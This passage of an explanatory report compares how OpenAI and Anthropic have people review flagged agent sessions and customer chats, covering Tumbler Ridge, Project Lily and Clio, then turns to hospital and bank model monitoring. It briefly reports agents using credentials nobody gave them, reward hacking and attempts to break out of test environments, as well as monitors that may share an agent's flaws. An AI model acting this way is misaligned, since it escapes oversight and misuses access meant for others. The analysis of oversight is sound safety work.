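OpenAI faces the same question, since its monitor is also one of its own models. A capable monitor can follow a complicated session that a weaker one would misread, but if it shares the agent's flaws, it may accept the same bad reasoning. In April, Anthropic's second monitor was Opus 4.6, which is less capable than Mythos Preview, one of the models it monitored. The two could still share flaws, because they come from the same company and had similar training.

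Anthropic has also added a 24-hour review of a new model's alignment before agents throughout the company can run on it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. A day is short for this purpose, because the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only in later internal use, and the long, networked tasks that worried Anthropic most are hard to test quickly. The institute concludes that companies should put more weight on releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use.

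After the incidents of July 2026, Anthropic introduced a faster review for its tests, in which a classifier checks for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the agent's tool carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments, some of which remained paused until people could review them by hand.

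Anthropic also asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt comparable rules. They should give their monitor the limits of each exercise, and the monitor should end the run and alert a person if the model exceeds them.

### The two arrangements side by side

The table compares the routine monitoring of agents at the two companies and leaves out the separate checks on training and testing.

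| | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, April to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 99.9% of internal coding traffic | From all traffic down to 0.02%, depending on its type; wider since 31 August |
| Monitor | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Two monitors based on Claude Opus models, followed by automated filters and summaries |
| Delay before the monitor reads | Up to 30 minutes after a session ends | Undisclosed |
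| Delay before a person reads | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| First human reviewers | Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation teams | AI control researchers |
| Number of reviewers | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Volume for people | About 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, many of them staged | About 50 transcripts a week |
| Known responses | Investigating, rewriting an agent's instructions, updating safeguards | Escalating, reversing an agent's actions, patching monitors, changing training |
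| Power of a reviewer to stop an agent alone | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Published results | No real session at the highest severity; monitor flagged everything that employees had reported | In one small test, the filters passed on 4 of 5 planted transcripts |

OpenAI's thousand alerts in five months come to about 46 a week, close to the 50 transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read. This is probably a coincidence, because the companies count different things. OpenAI counts sessions that reached a certain level of severity, so if its agents behaved twice as badly next month, its reviewers should receive about twice as many alerts. Anthropic's summaries pick out the most concerning cases, which is more like a ranking. In a bad month, the researchers could still read 50 transcripts a week, and the lower-ranked cases would go unread.

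If reviewers read every case above a fixed level of severity, they can see when the agents' behaviour changes, but they may be overwhelmed. Reading only the top-ranked cases limits their workload, but it can hide such a change unless somebody also tracks the number of flags before filtering. Anthropic could do this, since its reports give such figures. Neither company has explained what it does when more cases deserve attention than its reviewers can read.

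The two companies also disclose different things. OpenAI has reported almost complete coverage and a short delay, but not how many of its alerts were real. Anthropic has reported how few transcripts people read, how much its filters discard and where those filters failed in a small test, but not the delay for either human or automated review. A ranking based on these figures would mostly reflect what each company chose to disclose.

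Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published comparable accounts of how people review their internal agents. The probes that Google DeepMind has described monitor requests to Gemini rather than the company's internal agents. thezvi recounts a remark by Elon Musk, the head of xAI, that the company has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, but questions whether this is accurate. Even if it is, the remark does not establish who reads flagged transcripts. The lack of published information is not evidence of how carefully these companies review their agents.

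### What the user, the researcher and the security analyst each know

In the earlier example, an agent finished its job with another employee's access key. The engineer who gave it the task, a safety researcher and a security analyst could all examine that session, and each would notice different things.

The engineer knows what she asked for, and she may be at her desk while the agent works. In February Anthropic reported that users usually have to approve a command before Claude Code runs it, unless it is on their list of allowed commands. The company considers this check weak because nearly every command is harmless, so users get used to approving them and stop looking closely. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without approval.

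Two months later Anthropic described its staff as more careful, saying that they know the typical mistakes of Mythos Preview, such as insecure code and exaggerated research results, and usually review its work because they would have to deal with the consequences. Both descriptions can be true, since someone can approve a command without thinking and still check the finished code. But checking the finished work mainly catches errors that affect its quality. The engineer's sales data arrived on time, so she had little reason to ask how the agent got into the folder.

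Users report problems through a feedback button or in internal chat channels, and Anthropic finds them especially willing to do so in the first days with a new model. This helps the company notice new kinds of misbehaviour quickly. It also means the number of reports may fall as people get used to a model, even if its behaviour hasn't improved.

Before new code enters Anthropic's shared codebases, a colleague reviews it, and a Claude model checks it for common errors, obvious security holes and differences between what the change is supposed to do and what it does. This review is well suited to catching a harmful line of code, but it would probably miss the borrowed key, because a colleague who reads the finished change does not necessarily see the session that produced it.

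Safety researchers have experience with many sessions. Anthropic's reviewers work on AI control, a field that studies how to prevent AI models from causing harm even if they are trying to. A researcher might recognise the borrowed key as the latest of several cases in which agents used credentials nobody had given them, but she would be less likely to know whether this team shares its keys. She also sees only what the filters pass on, and her interest in deliberate sabotage could lead her to treat ordinary carelessness as unimportant, even when it destroys more work.

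A security analyst can find out who owns an access key, what else it gives access to and where it has been used, and may be able to revoke it within minutes. But the analyst's usual tools are designed mainly to catch people. Anthropic's security monitoring, for example, looks mainly for outside attackers and malicious employees, though the company expects that it may also restrain a misbehaving model. An agent often works with permissions that an employee gave it, so a tool that searches for intruders may mistake the agent's actions for the employee's. An analyst who reads the transcript can tell the difference, but may not know whether the model's reasoning is a one-off or part of a pattern.

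OpenAI's choice to involve both a safety team and a security team therefore makes sense, as long as the two talk to each other and know which of them decides. OpenAI has not described how the teams divide the work. At Anthropic, a researcher sees the case first. If it seems important, staff report it in the company's internal chat and then decide how much effort to put into investigating it.

Anthropic is more likely to assign a well-staffed team to a major problem it has already observed, such as reward hacking, than to investigate rare failures with no clear path to serious harm. This is a sensible way to use scarce staff, but the first sign of a serious problem may well be a single strange transcript, found before anyone can show what harm it might lead to. A written rule for such cases, for example that a second person must agree before anyone closes one, would reduce the risk of missing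 a serious problem and add little work when researchers read only 50 transcripts a week.

An investigation can lead staff to reverse what the agent did, search for similar actions elsewhere, tighten security or change how the company trains its next model. People do most of this work, some of it in person, so it would be difficult for a model to interfere by tampering with their messages. Anthropic has not measured how well its investigations find misaligned behaviour. It expects them to catch blatant cases but considers them less reliable where the evidence is ambiguous.

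## Who reads customers' conversations, and what may they do?

AI companies also review what their customers do. An engineer who runs an agent at work can expect her employer to keep a record, but someone who tells a chatbot about a divorce may not expect a stranger to read the conversation. That stranger may be able to close the account or start a process that ends with a call to the police.

At Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, automated systems first scan for misuse, and people examine some of what they flag. Other people, working under different rules, read conversations to rate the model's answers.

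### From a flag to a ban

Google automatically scans traffic on the Gemini API, the service through which developers use its models, for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. If a developer's project "consistently exhibits suspicious activity", authorised staff may review it. For this purpose, Google keeps prompts, any accompanying context and replies for 55 days. It does not train models on these logs, and staff can open them only through an internal review-management platform.

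One project can serve thousands of people, so a reviewer may be reading messages from users who have never dealt with Google directly. It therefore makes sense to ask the developer what the project is for before restricting it. A request that looks dangerous on its own may come from a product that trains security staff.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a longer process for ChatGPT. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching (which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files) flag accounts and conversations. Trained reviewers then read the flagged exchange and the conversation around it, and consider any relevant earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the user's other accounts and tries to stop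 the person from opening new ones.

OpenAI investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm more thoroughly, rating the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's and reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent without showing them the conversation. OpenAI's description of this process doesn't include a retention period or the number of reviewers.

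At Anthropic, the Safeguards Team can warn users, suspend them or end their access. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that only a few designated staff, working in a secure environment, may read conversations flagged for breaking the company's usage policy.

### What a reversal rate measures

All three companies let customers appeal. Anthropic (2025) reports that it banned 690,000 accounts between January and June 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, granting just under 3 per cent of appeals.

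The share of bans that were wrong may be higher than the one in 690 that Anthropic reversed, because about 95 per cent of the bans led to no appeal. Someone who runs hundreds of spam accounts will probably just open more, and an innocent user may switch to another chatbot. Anthropic would report 1,000 reversals if 1,000 bans were mistakes and all of those users appealed successfully, but also if 10,000 were mistakes and one in ten of those users did. The error rate would be 0.14 per cent in the first case and 1.4 per cent in the second.

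The 3 per cent figure is just as ambiguous. It could be low because the bans were sound or because the people who handle appeals rarely contradict their colleagues. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period. Anthropic itself concluded that about 1,000 bans should not stand, so that is a minimum for the number of mistaken bans. To estimate the real error rate, it would need to re-examine a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

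Appeals also don't help identify cases in which reviewers did too little, because nobody appeals a decision to leave an account open or not to call the police.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school before killing herself. Ten days later OpenAI confirmed that it had banned her ChatGPT account in 2025 and had considered telling the police, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026).

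In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and that human reviewers then examined it. They had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether the case warranted a referral to the police. OpenAI found that she had broken the rules and banned the account, but it decided that the case did not warrant a referral.

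Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the user had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. These details come from anonymous sources, but OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral.

The threshold at the time was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent planning. It told CityNews that it tries not to over-enforce, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might refer users to the police, Futurism asked how the company would stop people from posing as someone else and typing threats to send armed police to that person's home.

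Accounts differ on who made the decision. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the complaint alleges that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but the company's leadership declined. The claim that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff rests on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

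In November Brian Fishman, who heads strategic risks policy at OpenAI, gave evidence to a British public inquiry into an earlier attack. According to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a brief secondary account, he said that experts on the legal team make such judgement calls. This describes the usual arrangement but does not establish who decided in June 2025.

Under either account, the automated system worked as intended and people read what it found. If the province is right, those reviewers recognised the danger but lacked the authority to act on it. If OpenAI's account is complete, they applied a threshold that was too strict for this case.

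The ban did little because the user had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. The company discovered the account only after her name became public. Closing an account without telling anyone outside the company gives the police no information and ends the conversation in which reviewers might have seen things get worse.

It is much less certain that a call would have prevented the attack. B.C. claims in its lawsuit that one could have, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. But police had already visited the household several times over mental health concerns. Evidence that she was describing gun violence might have given them grounds to do more, or it might have led only to another visit. OpenAI has refused to show the conversations to provincial officials, so outsiders cannot judge how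 alarming they were. It also does not appear to have published how many accounts that looked just as worrying in June 2025 led to no violence, a figure needed to set a fair threshold for such calls.

The rules left OpenAI to decide whether to share data with the authorities. According to the complaint, its privacy policy for users outside the European Union and the United States already allowed it to do so to protect the public. Canada's privacy law did not require it to, as Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports.

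### New criteria and 200 referrals

O'Leary's letter states that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible "several months ago". A case can now qualify for referral even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack, and OpenAI would have referred the June 2025 account under these criteria. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer. The date matters because a company that lowers its threshold can recheck earlier bans against the new one if it still has the records. The letter does not mention any such review.

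OpenAI also promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use. In March, Altman agreed to report on the company's new detection systems, according to CKOM. He also agreed to let Canadian experts into its safety office, according to CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026). He later apologised publicly for not alerting the police.

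British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called OpenAI's commitments "cold comfort" and asked for a national reporting threshold, arguing that companies can't be trusted to set their own. In September a journalist published some of the shooter's conversations. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) covers the federal government's response.

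On 30 October OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, roughly one for every 4.5 million of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users. The company gave no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026) and no baseline (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). Without figures for earlier quarters, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the new criteria changed the number of referrals. The total also doesn't show how many cases reviewers considered or how often the police found a real danger.

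Some answers may come in OpenAI's first Community Safety Report. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that it is due in early 2027, with updates every six months. According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, it will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymised examples. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end conversations in which a user fixates on violence, and repeated episodes could lead to a temporary suspension. These steps are automated, so they can take effect before a reviewer reads the conversation.

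The referrals are easy to confuse with other numbers that OpenAI publishes. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives counts for January to June 2026, and OpenAI gives the government requests for the half-year before:

| Type of contact | Who starts it | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children | OpenAI | – | 126,597 |
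| Requests for the content of conversations | Authorities | 75 | 146 |
| Requests for other user data | Authorities | 224 | 620 |
| Emergency requests | Authorities | 10 | 28 |

The 126,597 child-safety reports far outnumber the police referrals, but this is not a count of people, because OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or one image. Government requests roughly doubled or tripled within half a year. Governments can request data even when OpenAI's reviewers have noticed nothing, but OpenAI can provide only the data it still has.

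Anthropic also reported two Claude conversations to the police within six weeks, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a commentator's blog post (Brinsa, 2026). Brinsa found no published threshold for reporting either one.

### Project Lily and the rating of answers

Many of the people who read ChatGPT conversations do so to rate the replies rather than to look for misuse. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation by the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents and real prompts, found that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors for this work. The material they read can include whole conversations. They criticise ChatGPT's answers, for example when it flatters the user or talks about itself as if it were human, and OpenAI uses their ratings to improve its models.

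| | Misuse review | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Which conversations | Those that a system has flagged | Real conversations, including ordinary ones |
| What the reader judges | Whether the user broke a rule or may cause harm | Whether the model answered well |
| What the reader knows about the user | Account and earlier behaviour, where relevant | No username |
| What can follow | Dismissal, a ban or a report to the police | A change in how the model answers |

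A misuse reviewer has to know which account she is judging, but a rater doesn't need to know who wrote the prompt. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach the contractors, but it acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. Even with names removed, someone who describes a rare illness, a job and a small town may be easy to identify.

Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, describes two privacy weaknesses. Contractors can see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live. OpenAI also says that Privacy Filter, the model that strips personal data, can make mistakes, overlook uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context.

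404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. A person who works with the prompts told 404 Media that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models, but says it does so only for users who have turned the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google tells users of its Gemini app that people review some saved chats.

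In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that an organisation's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. Constantin concludes that OpenAI had to tell users at that point, even if its contractors can't work out who they are. This is a reasonable reading, but the case did not concern OpenAI, and a regulator would still have to decide whether a help page tells people enough.

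Quality raters may also come across a threat that no automated system has flagged. A company that employs hundreds of raters therefore needs a way for them to report the threat and for someone else to trace the account. This makes the two kinds of reader less separate than they appear in the table.

### Finding patterns with less reading

Companies can sometimes learn what they need without anyone reading the conversations. Tamkin and colleagues built Clio at Anthropic to study how people use Claude. It works in five steps:

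1. A model records certain attributes of each conversation, such as its topic and language. Ordinary software adds simple ones, such as the number of turns.
2. Clio converts each topic description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A method called k-means then sorts the lists into a chosen number of groups. It puts each list in the group whose average is closest, recalculates the averages and repeats this until the groups stop changing.
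3. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. Clio arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad ones.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map, where they can, for instance, colour each one by how often Claude refused.

Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model leaves out private details when it summarises a conversation, and again when it summarises a group. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations. Finally, a model checks the group summaries and removes any that still contain private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, the researchers found no private data in the final groups.

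The researchers also tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they knew. It assigned them to the correct broad category with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for guessing. Real conversations are probably messier. Clio costs about $49 to run on 100,000 conversations.

Clio has also exposed coordinated misuse. In one case, many accounts were asking for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed them.

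Clio can also check other monitors. The researchers had a Claude model score conversations for how concerning they were and compared the scores with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across groups of conversations, the two agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be perfect agreement). The disagreements were more useful, showing that the classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on CVs, programming questions related to security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers had also flagged only 31 per cent of a group of role-play conversations with sensitive themes and no restrictions. The researchers treated the model's scores as the truth, so the comparison would miss any mistakes that the model shares with the classifiers.

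Clio finds patterns across many conversations, but Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for spotting a single example of extreme misuse. A conversation in which one person describes a shooting to a chatbot would probably go unnoticed in a large group about crime fiction.

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off two privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. Clio reduces how much these staff read, but they still read a user's conversations before acting against the account, because Anthropic does not ban anyone on the basis of a Clio group alone.

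A 2026 pilot took a similar approach with outsiders, giving independent researchers findings but not the raw transcripts. This means fewer people read users' conversations, but the researchers cannot check a summary against the conversation behind it, so they have to trust the company's selection and the model's summaries.

### How long to keep conversations

Both sides of the argument about retention have a strong case. A user who intends harm may reveal it over weeks, one harmless-looking question at a time. OpenAI says that some risks become clear only across a long conversation or several of them. If a company deletes records quickly, its reviewers see only fragments. If Google's 55-day limit had applied to the Tumbler Ridge account, conversations from June 2025 would have been gone by the end of August, more than five months before the attack, and no one could have revisited them afterward.

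Nearly everyone whose conversations a company keeps has done nothing wrong. Many use a chatbot as a therapist or a friend and tell it things they have told nobody else. The longer the company stores these conversations, the more staff can read them, the more time thieves have to steal them, and the more material authorities can demand. People who know this may stop asking for help, including some who are thinking about violence and might have accepted a referral to a crisis line.

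A company can reduce the conflict by keeping ordinary conversations briefly and flagged ones for longer. It then depends on its automated systems to flag early the conversations that will matter later, which is hardest in cases that develop slowly. Telling users plainly that people may read their chats, when and for what purpose, has far fewer drawbacks. It lets users decide what to write, though the reading is just as intrusive.

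### The people who do the reading

There is much less evidence about reviewers than about the conversations they read. Tamkin and colleagues cite the strain on reviewers as one reason for building Clio, since the work is repetitive and the content can be distressing, but they did not measure either effect. Google's and OpenAI's published policies and statements on misuse review do not mention shift lengths, targets or psychological support.

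Automated hash matching can identify a known image of child abuse without anyone having to look at it again, and classifiers save people from reading millions of harmless chats. But the work left for human reviewers is worse on average. A reviewer who sees only flagged conversations may spend most of the day on threats, abuse and suicidal users. She may also have to decide within minutes whether a stranger is writing fiction or planning to kill someone, and may never learn whether she was right.

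## How do hospitals and banks assign people to watch deployed models?

Unlike people who review chatbot conversations, hospitals and banks usually learn whether a model's prediction was right, because they later see whether the patient developed an infection or the borrower repaid the loan. They can therefore compare predictions with results and agree in advance how much error to accept. They have also had longer to work out who should make these comparisons, although many hospitals still do little of this work.

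### Five metrics

Most of these models output a single number, such as the chance that a patient will become seriously ill. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a review with recommendations for hospitals, includes the following metrics among those to track after deployment:

| Metric | What it measures | Why it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | How much the incoming data differ from earlier data | A new group of patients, or a new laboratory machine |
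| Calibration | Whether events happen as often as the model predicts | A disease has become more common, or treatment has improved |
| Error rates by group | False alarms and misses, counted separately for each group of people or each site | The model suits one hospital better than another |
| Override rate | The share of alerts or recommendations that users reject | The alerts have got worse, or users have stopped reading them |
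| Alert volume | Alerts per day, or the share of patients who trigger one | Patients are sicker, or someone has changed the threshold |

A calibration check compares the number of cases a model predicts with the number that occur. If a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10 per cent risk of an infection, about 100 of them should develop it. If 160 do, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 1.6. Chance would rarely shift the count by more than 20, so the model is underestimating the risk. With only 50 patients, 5 expected cases and 8 observed ones would give the same ratio, but chance alone would produce 8 or more about one time in eight. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports ratios of 1.4 and 1.5 for two versions of a model at a Dutch teaching hospital, so an error of about this size is realistic.

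Staff can correct a uniform error without rebuilding the model. To raise a predicted risk of 10 per cent (odds of 1 to 9) to 16 per cent (odds of about 1 to 5.25), they multiply the odds behind every prediction by about 1.7. A predicted risk of 30 per cent then becomes about 42 per cent. The correction does not change the ranking of patients or the AUROC, which depends only on that ranking, so a team that tracked only the AUROC would not have noticed the error.

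The correction can still be wrong for particular groups. If 500 of the 1,000 patients are on a cancer ward and 110 of those 500 develop the infection, the rate is 22 per cent on the ward and 10 per cent elsewhere. The original predictions were right for patients outside the ward, so the correction would make their predictions too high. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also warns that a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or patient group.

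Override rates need a second measurement to be useful. If 15 per cent of alerts are right and nurses reject 85 per cent of all alerts, the nurses may be judging perfectly or rejecting alerts at random. The hospital can tell which by checking what happened to the patients whose alerts the nurses rejected.

Alert volume can change quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from one model three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average and raised the share who triggered alerts, but can't explain the rise in total alerts because removing patients doesn't add alerts. The researchers did not test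 whether the extra alerts were accurate.

Even known outcomes can arrive late or mislead. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests that a hospital waiting 30 days to learn whether patients survived can track five-day survival as an early warning. A harder problem is that clinicians change outcomes by acting on predictions, as Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) describe in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. If a model correctly predicts 16 infections among 100 patients and early treatment prevents half of them, staff will count 8 and may conclude that the model overestimates risk.

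### Who watches a model in a hospital

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed two national surveys of US hospitals in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. ASTP, the government health technology office that published their brief, reports that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66 per cent in 2023. Hospitals buy many of these models, and according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, 80 per cent of hospitals used models from the company that supplies their electronic health records.

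The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) reports that most hospitals share responsibility among several parties, and *Predictive AI Adoption Climbs as Hospitals Tighten Governance* lists hospital leadership, clinical governance and specialised AI committees among them. This brings together people who know medicine, data and the hospital's software, but when a chart shows a possible problem, each group may assume that another will act.

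Recommendations for these committees are fairly consistent. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a surgeons' society recommends that each hospital have a committee of AI and informatics experts, clinicians and patients, and audit performance periodically. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, says hospitals should decide in advance what to monitor, how often to check it, who is accountable, and when to restrict, suspend or retire a model. It presents this list as a synthesis of the literature, not a tested checklist. There appears to be no standard interval between performance reviews.

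The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. Wong and colleagues do not record who made the decision. The complaints led to the pause well before the researchers published their alert counts, which is a good reason to give frontline staff a quick way to report problems and to give someone the authority to act on them within days. The hospital could pause the alerts because its clinicians could still look for sepsis without them.

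Hospital practice lags behind the recommendations. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found that 16 of 19 governance frameworks call for maintenance and monitoring, but MedTech Dive reports that only 61 per cent of the hospitals that used predictive models in the 2023 survey had evaluated them. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* (2025) gives a figure of 44 per cent, which appears to refer to checks for bias.

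*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58 per cent of US hospitals monitored deployed models in 2024, but that most of these hospitals did not check continuously for drift. The review takes these figures from another study and words them inconsistently, so they are approximate. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. Both can be true, since a hospital may monitor one important model and neglect many others.

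Differences in resources probably explain part of the gap. Larger, urban and system-affiliated hospitals were more likely to evaluate models on their own patients. None of these surveys appears to report how many people monitor the models or how many hours they spend on it.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a thorough test.

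Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, so its recall was 33 per cent and its precision about 12 per cent. Wong and colleagues also measured what the model added to clinicians' existing work, and found that it identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

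The University of Michigan team measured an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Much of this gap came from different definitions of sepsis. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can score well under that definition by detecting what doctors already suspect. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

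Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis and cancer were more common.

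In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. To compare the sites, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

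| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision per hospital visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case within the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and a precision of 7 to 14 per cent. But a threshold that works at Emory would miss many more patients at Michigan, so each hospital has to choose its own threshold.

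The second version gives no reliable score in the first hour unless blood count results are available, so the researchers excluded patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. Counting those patients as misses lowers recall at Michigan from 60 to about 42 per cent.

The researchers also warn that alerts may have led doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study was not designed to test whether the model saves lives.

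One way to avoid this problem is to run a model without showing anyone its scores, so the scores cannot influence treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports running the second version this way at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, before the group decided whether to use it. The researchers recorded scores for 198,494 hospital visits over more than five months and found no drift when they checked week by week.

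The same visits contained 2,366, 3,881 or 5,832 sepsis cases under three standard definitions, and the AUROC was 0.94, 0.85 or 0.89 respectively. A committee therefore has to choose a definition before it can agree on an acceptable error rate. The overall figures also overstated performance, because two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, few of whom had sepsis. Among emergency patients admitted to the hospital, the AUROC under the third definition was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall.

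Hospitals were slow to drop the first version after the published criticism. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic said that more than 100 organisations still used it, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version.

### How banks divide the work

US bank regulators have set out who does what in more detail. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance that had shaped bank practice since 2011. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they withdrew, including 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

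The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) builds on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who can get a model changed. They need relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings.

An invented loan model shows how the roles fit together:

1. The developers write down what the model is for and add it to the bank's inventory, a record of every model in use or under development.
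2. Validators who did not build the model examine its assumptions, data and test results, normally before anyone uses it. If the bank needs it sooner, it can limit the model's use or watch it more closely.
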